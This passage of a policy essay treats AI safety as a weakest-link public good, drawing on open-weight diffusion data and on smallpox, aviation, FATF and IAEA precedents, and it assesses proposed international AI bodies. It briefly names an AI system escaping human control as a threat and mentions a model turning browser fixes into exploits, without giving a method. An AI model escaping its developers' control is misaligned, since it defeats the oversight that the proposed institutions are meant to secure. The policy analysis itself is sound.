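### How diffusion adds to the number

When only one developer has a model with a dangerous ability, only that developer's safeguards matter. Each competitor that catches up adds another party whose failure could expose everyone. Once one of them publishes its model's weights, everyone who downloads them becomes such a party too.

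Researchers measure this diffusion by estimating how long ago a closed model first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the models on an index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) made the comparison in October 2026 on an index of hacking ability that the research group Epoch AI maintains.

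| Estimate | Ability compared | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Ergo, from Amazon | 177 days |

The lag has no clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen for most of 2025, but Barry's later estimate is near the top of AISI's new range. Epoch AI's figure for the average lag in general ability rose from about three months in its October 2025 estimate to four months for early 2026. Results also vary with the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December only because 29 more days had passed.

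In all these estimates, a new ability reaches open-weight models within months. It becomes available on consumer hardware within a year, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*. These models can also be cheap to run. In AISI's tests, an attempt at a simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models.

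With so many potential users, it is unrealistic to rely on all of them to show restraint. If 1,000 people download a model and each has a 99.9% chance of using it responsibly, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. One exception may be enough for serious harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warns that AI could let "a single motivated actor" do what once took teams of experts. The developer also cannot recall the copies after release.

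Diffusion has the opposite effect on the protection of weights. Once anyone can download a model for free, thieves gain little by stealing others of similar ability, so security still matters only for developers with better models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on one general index were closed and the next four were open.

### The case for concentrating on a few leaders

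Some evidence suggests that risk still depends mainly on a few developers, because new dangers tend to appear first in their models. AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep gaining abilities that open ones lack. The leaders may be further ahead than public comparisons show because, as Raschka notes, they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

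Blomquist and colleagues accept that most risks may originate in a handful of countries. They worry that describing AI safety as a global public good could make the leading developers and their governments less accountable by spreading responsibility across everyone. A small group of states also has an advantage, because some of them may gain so much from a public good that they will supply it whatever the others do. The economist Mancur Olson called such a group a "privileged group".

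This argument is strongest for dangers that come from the most capable systems, such as an AI system that escapes human control. The leaders will face those dangers first, so their alignment research and their restraint matter most. But their restraint alone delays the danger only until others catch up. That could take longer than the measured lag, because some followers learn by copying the leaders' models and might slow down if the leaders did. For lasting protection, the followers would have to adopt the leaders' safety methods or show the same restraint.

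The argument is weaker for misuse. A model that can help somebody build a weapon remains dangerous after a better model appears, unless defenders have used the time to remove the weakness it exploits. Software makers can sometimes do that by issuing security fixes, but the fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

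## What does a weakest-link problem require of an institution?

A weakest-link good improves only when the lowest contributor does more, so an institution has to find out what is holding that contributor back. If a state lacks the money, staff or skills to do more, the institution needs to help it build capacity. If the state is able to do more but unsure that others will match its effort, the institution needs to monitor what they all contribute. If the state is unwilling because the burden of its share outweighs the benefit it gets from the good, the institution needs to enforce contributions.

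### Unable, unsure or unwilling

The four-state example shows what happens when the remedy doesn't fit the problem. A state loses 1 for each unit of effort it contributes and gains 1.5 from each unit of the good. Three states are ready to contribute one unit each, but the fourth holds back. The table shows how each remedy affects the fourth state.

| The fourth state | Capacity-building | Monitoring | Penalty |
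|---|---|---|---|
| Unable: can manage only 0.2 | Raises the level from 0.2 to 1 | Confirms that 0.2 is its limit, so the others cut back to 0.2 | Makes it poorer and leaves the level at 0.2 |
| Unsure: sees a 50% chance that all the others will contribute | Leaves that chance at 50%, when it needs more than 67% | Can raise its confidence above 67% | Forces it into a gamble that loses 0.25 on average, so it may refuse to join |
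| Unwilling: gains only 0.4 from each unit | Adds to abilities it has no wish to use | Proves that the others contribute, though it would still lose 0.6 by joining them | Works if the penalty exceeds 0.6 |

A penalty can still reduce doubt if it applies to every state, because each then has more reason to expect the others to contribute. An unwilling state may respond to payment instead of punishment, as the section before last showed, or to help that cuts its costs below 0.4.

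*Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication*, a systematic review, distinguishes doubt from unwillingness by looking at the last country still to act. The review treats eradication as a coordination game if that country would gain by eliminating the disease once all the others had. If the world as a whole would gain but that country would not, somebody has to offer it incentives or threaten it with disincentives.

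The harder task is to tell whether a state is unwilling or unable to contribute. An unwilling state has a reason to claim to be poor, since that brings aid instead of penalties, and a poor state may hide its weakness to avoid embarrassment. In a model where each player knows only its own costs, Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, find that lower expected costs for even one player benefit everyone. But they also give examples in which transferring technology achieves nothing, and others in which talks are useless because the players cannot say enough about their situations. Visiting inspectors can often see whether a country lacks equipment or leaves it unused, so an institution needs some monitoring even if its main job is to give aid.

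### Who pays to help the weakest?

When anyone pays to raise the lowest contribution to a weakest-link good, everyone benefits. Aid to the lowest contributor is therefore itself a public good, and rich states can free ride on each other's aid.

Suppose the fourth state can contribute nothing until somebody trains and equips it, at a cost of 0.9. Each of the other three would then gain 0.5 after paying for its own effort. Their combined gain of 1.5 is more than the aid costs, but none of them would pay 0.9 alone. They could pay 0.3 each, but two could also cover the cost at 0.45 each and still gain, so each of the three has a reason to wait for the other two to pay.

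One large beneficiary can resolve a deadlock over funding. The United States spent $92.8 million on smallpox vaccinations at home in 1968, nearly all of which it could save once the disease was gone. International donors gave $98 million over the whole eradication campaign from 1967 to 1979, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The United States could have paid that entire sum and recovered it in little more than a year. It was the largest donor, yet the campaign was often short of money. A country with this much to gain is likely to give aid, but the aid may still arrive late or fall short.

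### Money or help in kind

A donor can send money, or it can send vaccines, equipment and experts. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, work out when a self-interested donor gains by sending money. In their model the recipient spends part of any extra income on the public good and keeps the rest for itself, and the donor then matches the recipient's higher contribution. If the recipient spends a fraction f of each extra dollar on the good, the donor gains only if it values a unit of the good at more than

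(1 + f) / f

dollars. With f at one quarter, a dollar of aid raises the recipient's contribution by 25 cents, and the donor spends another 25 cents to match it. It has paid $1.25 for a quarter of a unit, or $5 a unit.

For a best-shot good, the same donor would send nothing and do the work itself. For a summation good, it would send money only if the recipient could produce the good more cheaply.

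A small gift in kind may raise a poor state's contribution no more than cash would, because the state can cut its own spending on the good and use the money for something else. Suppose the state has resources of 4 and likes to devote a quarter of what it has to the good, so it contributes 1. If it receives 1 in cash, it contributes 1.25. If it receives equipment worth 1 instead, it still wants a total of 1.25, so it cuts its own spending to 0.25. Equipment can do more than cash when the gift is larger. A gift of 2 in cash would raise the contribution to 1.5, whereas equipment worth 2 raises it to 2, provided the state can't sell what it doesn't want.

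Money has advantages too. Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler showed in 2002 that giving money can leave both donor and recipient better off than help in kind when the two are equally efficient at producing the good. The case for money is stronger if the recipient can produce the good more cheaply, as Caparrós and Finus (2016) note in an early version of their work on weakest-link treaties. For example, a state with competent, inexpensive nurses needs money for their wages more than it needs foreign doctors.

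Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, tested the two kinds of aid on students in New Zealand. Each pair had a rich and a poor player, who had 10 units of wealth between them and played 30 rounds. With the amounts used, the good would in theory always reach a level of 3 under either kind of aid. The table gives the average level over the last 20 rounds.

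| Wealth of rich and poor player | Aid in money | Aid in kind |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

Rich players gave about the same amount of aid in either form, so the difference in results came from what happened after they gave it. When the gap in wealth was large, poor players who received money spent too much of it on themselves. When the gap was small, aid in kind led to more waste because the two players' contributions often failed to match. Given a choice, rich players preferred to give in kind whatever the gap, even when money would have served them better. The differences are modest, and a student with 1.75 tokens is a crude stand-in for a poor country. Still, the experiment gives some support to sending goods and staff to the weakest states and money to those that can nearly manage alone.

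A third option is money that the recipient may spend only on the public good. Jayaraman and Kanbur expect this to achieve more per dollar, but it requires a contract that the donor will enforce. A donor who cares about the recipient's welfare may be reluctant to cut off aid after a breach, and a recipient who knows this has less reason to comply.

### Treaties that pay reluctant members

*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) finds that a treaty to supply a weakest-link public good achieves nothing without payments between its members. With payments, large differences between states can help the treaty succeed.

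In an example with three states, two value each unit of the good at 2 and the third values it at 8. An effort of q costs each state q²/2. Left to themselves, the first two states want a level of 2, and the third has no reason to do more than match them. The best level for the three together is 4.

| | Level of 2, no treaty | Level of 4, treaty without payments | Level of 4, with 3 paid to each less interested state |
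|---|---|---|---|
| Each less interested state | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| The most interested state | 14 | 24 | 18 |

Without payments, the less interested states lose by joining, so they stay out. Payments make all three states better off. No state then wants to leave, because if one of the less interested states left, it would go back to an effort of 2 and the others would drop to that level too. The state that left would lose its payment and gain nothing. A state that leaves a climate treaty, by contrast, still benefits from the emissions cuts of those who stay.

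Caparrós and Finus (2020) conclude in *The Corona-Pandemic*, a shorter account of the same theory, that even a treaty of all states can be stable if one state, or a few, want a much higher level of the public good than the rest. They see the relation between rich and poor countries in a pandemic as a promising case. However, the distributions of interest that make a treaty stable also tend to be those where it brings the smallest gains.

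One experiment tested identical players, who should not need a treaty if they reason perfectly. They played the seven-number game, in which large groups usually end up at the lowest number, but they could form teams that decided unanimously. Players confirmed 90% of the teams they proposed, and the lowest number was typically between 4 and 7. Unanimity helped because every member had to play the lowest number anyone on the team proposed, so nobody risked making a high effort alone.

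Nobody had yet run the experiment with unequal players and payments, the case that matters most for the theory. The treaty models also leave out help in kind and assume that members keep their promises after taking the money, though in practice compliance depends on monitoring.

### Four institutions that have tried

Institutions outside AI have dealt with weakest-link problems for decades, using different mixtures of help, inspection and pressure. The four examples below are the World Health Organization's smallpox campaign, safety audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) lists, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) safeguards.

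| Institution | Who monitors | Who pays for capacity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign | WHO staff, then independent commissions | Infected countries about two-thirds, donors one-third | None beyond persuasion |
| Aviation audits | ICAO and the FAA | Mostly the audited state, with some help from ICAO and donors | Public warnings; a freeze on new flights to the United States |
| FATF lists | Officials from other countries | The listed state, with help from donors, the IMF and the World Bank | Public listing, to which banks and investors respond |
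| IAEA safeguards | IAEA inspectors | The inspected state, with help from the agency and its members | Referral to the UN Security Council; loss of nuclear supplies |

### Smallpox eradication

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, agreed unanimously in 1959 to eradicate smallpox, but the campaign made limited progress for the next seven years. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, gives three reasons, which correspond to inability, unwillingness and doubt. The Assembly had set aside no special funds, and WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and five in the field working on the disease. In Brazil, South Africa and parts of eastern Africa, the common form of smallpox was mild, so governments had more urgent problems. Several large countries were outside WHO and told it little about their cases.

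In 1966 the World Health Assembly voted $2.4 million a year for smallpox eradication. Members paid through their regular dues, which made it harder for rich members to leave the bill to one another. WHO staff on the campaign rose to 50 in 1967 and later to more than 100. When the campaign began, there were 10 to 15 million cases a year in 31 countries and territories. The last natural outbreak occurred in October 1977. The campaign cost an average of $23 million a year.

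Much of the help came in kind, including vaccine, a simple two-pronged needle and kits for collecting specimens. WHO kept an emergency reserve that it could send out within 48 hours. But vaccine was of little use to a team without petrol, and national budgets often paid for only a few days of driving a month. WHO advanced cash for such local costs and required an account of how it was spent before advancing more. This is the tied money that Jayaraman and Kanbur describe, and the threat to withhold the next advance was small and routine enough for WHO to carry out.

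WHO could not compel anyone, so when officials stalled, its staff appealed to their superiors, sometimes to the head of state. *Towards the endgame and beyond* recounts that Ethiopia was among the hardest cases because famine was a much bigger problem there than mild smallpox. Local volunteers and helicopters helped the campaign reach remote areas, so outsiders carried much of the burden of a goal that mattered more to them than to Ethiopia.

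Monitoring mattered most at the end. Countries would stop vaccinating only if they believed that smallpox had disappeared everywhere, and some governments had hidden cases. WHO therefore sent independent commissions of scientists to check countries at least two years after their last known case. Indonesia told its commission in 1974 that it could go anywhere, see any records and question anyone, and most countries followed that precedent. The 22 commissions visited 63 countries.

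The earlier monitoring had failed at times. Smallpox was spreading again in Iran in 1970 and Iraq in 1971, but WHO did not know this for certain until 1972. Smallpox was also an unusually easy disease to eradicate, because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and the vaccine gave long protection. Polio, which often spreads without symptoms, has still not been eradicated after a much longer campaign. The smallpox campaign shows that aid and inspection can be enough without penalties, but only when almost every government wants the result or will at least let others do the work.

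### Aviation safety audits

An airline's safety depends on the authority that licenses its pilots and inspects its aircraft. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, states accept one another's certificates if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. For decades, nobody checked systematically whether they did. After an Avianca flight from Colombia ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, the FAA began to assess the authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States. It announced the programme in 1992. ICAO made its own audits compulsory for all members in 1999.

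The two programmes complement each other. ICAO audits every member and publishes the results, flagging the most serious failures as "significant safety concerns", but it cannot ground an airline. The FAA places each country it assesses in one of two categories. An airline from a Category 2 country can keep its existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on its flights under their own codes.

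Thailand's case shows how audits, penalties and outside help can work together. An ICAO audit in 2015 found that Thailand's aviation authority could not properly oversee the airlines it had licensed. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded the country to Category 2 that December. Thailand reorganised its authority and hired the consulting arm of the British regulator to help re-inspect its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025. The restrictions gave Thailand a reason to buy the skills it lacked, and it could afford them. A poorer state facing the same penalty might have lost its routes without being able to fix its oversight.

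The FAA has also downgraded friendly countries, including Israel in 2008, India in 2014 and Mexico in 2010 and 2021. Mexico's second downgrade lasted more than two years, during which its airlines could not add US routes while their American competitors could. The FAA gave Mexican officials technical help throughout.

These cases show that governments respond. It is harder to measure how many accidents the audits have prevented, because aircraft, navigation and training all improved over the same decades. Recorded compliance has also risen slowly. In the early 2020s, states had on average implemented a little under 70% of the audited requirements.

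The biggest gap in the audits is that they rate a country's aviation authority as a whole, which reveals little about any single aircraft design. The weak link can be in the country that inspects others most strictly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign authorities, but it had also certified the Boeing 737 MAX. A control system on that aircraft was involved in both the 2018 crash in Indonesia and the 2019 crash in Ethiopia, which together killed 346 people.

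### The Financial Action Task Force's grey list

Criminals can move money through whichever country checks it least, which is why Caparrós and Finus count measures against money laundering among weakest-link goods. The G7 set up the FATF in 1989 to write common standards. Officials from other countries visit each state and assess both its laws and how well they work. A state with serious gaps can go on the grey list, formally "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", with an agreed plan for getting off it. The worst cases go on a black list.

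Banks and investors punish countries on the grey list without the FATF asking its members to do so, because business with a listed country brings extra checks and legal risk. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In 2016, Matthew Collin and colleagues studied payments between banks and found a milder effect. The number of payments a listed country received fell by up to 10%, and the number it sent did not change. Listed countries often have other troubles that scare off investors, so the larger estimate deserves some caution.

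Listing does change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than similar unlisted countries. South Africa went on the grey list in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete and came off it in October 2025.

Changing what banks and police do is harder than changing laws. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still made poor use of them. A state that mainly wants to leave the list has reason to focus on passing laws, which assessors can verify more easily than good investigations.

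The penalty also harms people who have done nothing wrong, because some banks close the accounts of charities, small firms and migrants instead of checking them one by one. If a poor country is put on the list because it has too few trained investigators, the loss of investment leaves it with less money to hire them. Listing such a country without providing technical help at the same time is the mistake in the table's first row, penalizing inability.

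Politics also limits the list. The FATF decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put Russia on either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. North Korea and Iran have been on the black list for years, and other sanctions already cut them off from most banks, so the FATF has little more to threaten them with.

### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards protect a form of restraint, the promise by non-nuclear members of the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build weapons. The problem resembles a weakest-link one because a single new nuclear power can threaten its neighbours and tempt them to build weapons too. IAEA inspectors count nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with each state's declarations. This work costs roughly €150 million a year, most of it from members' dues. The agency also trains national officials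 to keep the accounts that its inspectors check.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency at first looked mainly at sites that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, so the states that most need watching can decline it.

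The agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. Suppliers of nuclear technology have often had more influence. In 1976 South Korea gave up plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, after the United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's nuclear power programme and called the alliance into question. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export most of the world's nuclear technology, has required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. The group weakened this rule in 2008 by exempting India, a large market with which it wanted better relations.

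North Korea is the clearest failure of enforcement. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts in 1992, so the monitoring worked. But North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It traded little with the countries that wanted to punish it, and China, on which it did depend, feared its collapse more than its weapons. Iran's case is more mixed. Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 agreement to limit its programme, but the United States left that agreement in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. A state has little reason to accept limits if the penalties may return even when it complies. Iran then steadily exceeded the limits, and it suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

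States with little interest in nuclear weapons are more likely to join the treaty. After adjusting for this, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated in 2016 that joining makes a state much less likely to pursue such weapons. Their estimate covers the treaty as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of inspections from the effects of alliances and export controls.

### When enforcement works

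Enforcement worked best where members controlled something the reluctant state needed and could not easily get elsewhere, such as access to US airports, foreign capital or reactor technology. The pressure to comply does not have to come from the standard itself. Arce and Sandler, in a 2002 study of regional public goods, describe how the 1988 Basel Accord set minimum capital for international banks in the G-10, a group of leading economies, to stop countries competing for business by lowering their standards. Customers then pressed banks elsewhere to adopt the same rules, though no treaty obliged them to.

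Withholding also works better when it does the enforcers little harm. A bank that avoids a grey-listed country is protecting itself, and a freeze on Mexican routes did US airlines no harm. Trade sanctions, by contrast, hurt the countries that impose them, so each country has a reason to leave them to others, and enforcement becomes another public good on which states free ride.

Exclusion works much better if it also removes the danger. It did little in the Valencia experiment, where the excluded player still set the level for everybody else. Caparrós and Finus cite another experiment, by Arno Riedl and colleagues, in which players could drop a low contributor from the group, so that person's contribution no longer counted. Those groups could reach the best outcome. Barring an unsafe airline resembles the Riedl experiment, because its aircraft no longer land in the country that barred it,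 while isolating North Korea resembles the Valencia one, because its weapons threaten other countries whether or not they trade with it.

Penalties probably work more often than the famous failures suggest. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of US sanctions deters states that depend on the United States from starting a nuclear weapons programme, so the only states that end up under sanctions are those that had least to lose. If that is right, members should attach conditions while a state still needs what they supply. By the time North Korea tested a bomb, penalties could no longer prevent it from building one.

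## Would the proposed AI agencies monitor, equip and enforce?

Of four prominent proposals for governing AI internationally, only jurisdictional certification makes monitoring, help for weak states and penalties for unwilling ones all part of its core design. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) bases this proposal partly on aviation audits. The other three are the Advanced AI Governance Organization, outlined in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues); a conditional AI safety treaty, recommended in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) after a review of earlier plans; and the "IAEA for AI" that OpenAI's founders called for in 2023.

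In the table, "core" means the task is part of the basic design, and "optional" means the proposal only raises it as a possibility.

| Proposal | Monitoring | Capacity-building | Penalties for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Organization | Optional: anything from self-reporting to inspections of data centres | Core: help with setting up and running regulation | Optional: loss of access to AI technology, computing power or markets |
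| Jurisdictional certification | Core: audits of each state's laws and regulators | Core: expert help on request | Core: import bans; export bans are optional |
| Conditional treaty | Core: model tests, chip tracking and site inspections | Optional: regional institutes for states without their own | Optional: trade incentives |
| IAEA for AI (2023) | Core: inspections, audits and tests | None | None, only limits on developers |

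### A standards body with optional inspections

The Governance Organization would aim to write safety standards and help states apply them, which suits states that are willing but lack expertise. It would also aim to check compliance, which matters where states gain by undercutting one another. Ho and colleagues leave the balance between these aims open, and warn that more intrusive monitoring will be harder for states to agree on.

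They suggest financial and technical support to attract members but don't say who would fund it. Rich states could therefore still wait for one another to pay for helping the weakest states. They also point out that many states outside the Financial Action Task Force adopt its standards because they believe it is in their interest. But part of that interest is probably avoiding its grey list. States might be slower to adopt AI standards if there were no penalty for ignoring them.

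International standards also take a long time to negotiate, and AI changes quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that small groups of leading or like-minded states may have to deal with urgent risks first, and that membership could be broader where long-term consensus matters more.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify whole countries. It would cover civilian AI only, leaving out systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. The process runs from a standard to a trade restriction:

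1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum rules. In one version, states must license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.
2. Each state writes the rules into its own law. Data centres must account for the chips they buy, report customers who train advanced models, and turn away unlicensed firms.
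3. The state's regulator supervises the firms, or asks the IAIO to do so.
4. The IAIO audits the state, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them, and decides whether to certify it.
5. Certified states refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting chips and models to those states.
6. As an option, a state must impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate.

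The last step deals with free riding on enforcement, because a state that stopped enforcing would lose its own access to certified markets.

How well this works depends on which states take part. Suppose a reluctant state would lose 0.6 by meeting the standard, as in the earlier example, and its exports are worth 2 to it. It will comply if the states enforcing the ban buy more than 30% of those exports. Three states that buy 25%, 15% and 10% can together threaten it with a loss of 1, which is enough. The threat is still 0.8 if the smallest buyer stops enforcing the ban, but it falls to 0.5 if the largest one stops, and the reluctant state then does better by refusing. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, they could set off a cascade of exits.

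The proposal is also the most detailed on helping weak states. A small country could ask the IAIO to inspect its firms, which would save it the cost of building a technical agency, updating it as standards change and protecting the data it collects. The country would still have to impose any legal penalties. The IAIO could also send experts, as happened in aviation after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan. Specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses.

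The case for trade restrictions rests partly on a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties on trade and finance were more likely than others to achieve their aims. But states may comply with trade agreements because they already wanted the trade. If so, adding a trade ban to a safety treaty might achieve less than the study suggests.

An import ban on AI also protects a country less than a flight ban does. An airliner barred from a country cannot crash there, but people can still download an open-weight model from an uncertified state, and criminals anywhere can use it. The ban takes away the developer's customers without removing the danger, much as exclusion failed in the Valencia experiment.

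Trager and colleagues leave inspection of the leading firms to the firms' own governments because international inspectors might spread their technical secrets. The IAIO would therefore have the least direct view of the firms that matter most. Even a strict national authority can miss a fault in its own country's product, as the American regulator did when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

### A treaty that could halt a project

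The conditional treaty would allow companies and governments to train powerful models only under supervision. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model that used more than a set amount of computing. They would do this during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that work on the model stopped. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management.

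States would verify compliance by tracking chip sales, monitoring data centres remotely and allowing on-site inspections. The treaty would cover both military and civilian AI. Scholefield and colleagues consider it essential that both the United States and China join.

The treaty's computing threshold specifies exactly which models need supervision, but its "unacceptable risk" standard is much less clear. Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that current tests could not certify a model as safe, so two institutes could examine similar models and reach opposite conclusions. In the weakest-link experiment by Carlsson and colleagues, a vague threshold was enough to make most groups fail.

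The precise standard goes out of date, however, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls tenfold every two years, roughly the rate that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* gives for the fall in training costs. To keep catching models of the same ability, a threshold that starts at T must fall after t years to

T × 10^(−t/2)

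A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to about 3 × 10²⁴ after one year and to 10²³ after four. A lower threshold covers more developers, which means more inspections and more parties who could fail. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the starting threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, and the suggested timetables for revising it range from once a year to every couple of months.

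The treaty's main weakness is that its listed provisions oblige states to stop dangerous projects but include no penalty for a state that refuses. Scholefield and colleagues suggest trade and shared benefits as promising incentives but do not include them in the treaty. As it stands, the treaty would reassure states that distrust one another but would do little to make an unwilling state comply.

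### Calls for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their agency would inspect any project above a certain level of ability or computing power, test whether it met safety standards, and restrict how developers release it. They suggested that companies first adopt such rules voluntarily and that individual countries then impose them. The following month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Altman made the comparison again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

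Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections and can expect help with civilian nuclear technology, some of which the agency provides. The OpenAI proposal includes inspections but offers countries nothing comparable in return. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests offering access to advanced AI, though the most valuable systems may also be the most dangerous to share.

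Guterres made the main call of autumn 2026 on 23 November, when he urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera). Independent oversight could reassure governments that doubt one another's promises. It would not train a poor country's regulators or persuade a government that wants no limits to accept them, so negotiators would have to add help and penalties.

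### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone furthest towards creating a new intergovernmental body. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

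The organisation was still being set up that autumn. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to do so. Three days later the foreign ministry said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China would keep working to get it running, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

Any state can join WAICO. The first 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia, according to the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union.

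A Council of members will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC, an organisation of communications authorities from mostly former Soviet states, also lists common technical standards and support for open-source AI. Neither account mentions inspections or penalties.

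WAICO's capacity-building helps countries obtain and use AI, but a weakest-link good requires a different capacity, the ability to meet a safety standard. Training programmers in Laos may benefit the country, but it does not strengthen any model's safeguards. Wider access to powerful open models could even increase the number of people on whose restraint safety depends.

WAICO could still become important for safety because China is its host and leading member. Chinese firms publish many of the most capable open-weight models, and their safeguards have lagged well behind the best. If WAICO's technical standards included a minimum level of protection against misuse, they would address one of the weakest points in current safeguards. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will shape the standards together or adopt China-led ones.

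In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other international arrangements for AI. They gave WAICO one point out of five for having a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership, which tied it for the lowest score. The agreement has supplied some of these features since they wrote in June. Their questions about who pays and who decides matter most for a weakest-link good, because a body without a dependable budget cannot promise help.

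### UN funds for capacity-building

The UN's plans for funding AI have relied on voluntary contributions. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body that Secretary-General Guterres appointed, recommended a global fund for AI that would supply computing power, data, and tools for testing models. Donors could give cash or help in kind. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion.

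The fund would provide $30 million per country if it were spread evenly over 100 countries. That would not buy a large data centre, but it could pay for a small team of inspectors for years. Most of the planned spending would help countries develop and use AI, so only the part spent on testing and regulation would contribute to a weakest-link good.

Voluntary contributions bring back the problem of donors waiting for one another to pay. The smallpox campaign partly avoided this in 1966 by drawing on members' regular dues. A fund for AI safety could do the same, or it could require each donor to pay only after the others had pledged their shares.

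### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, The Next Web reported that month. The signatories promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

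Company signatures are useful because companies control the models and can act before any legislature does. But in laboratory experiments, public pledges helped little without a precise minimum, and the wording "where appropriate" lets each company set its own minimum. The signatories could easily fix this by stating which models need outside tests, who may run them and how long before release they must take place.

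### Warning others in time

As explained in an earlier section, each incident report adds to what developers can learn from one another. But if a model escapes its developer's control or thieves copy its weights, only the people present may know, and if they don't send an urgent warning, reports from other companies can't make up for it.

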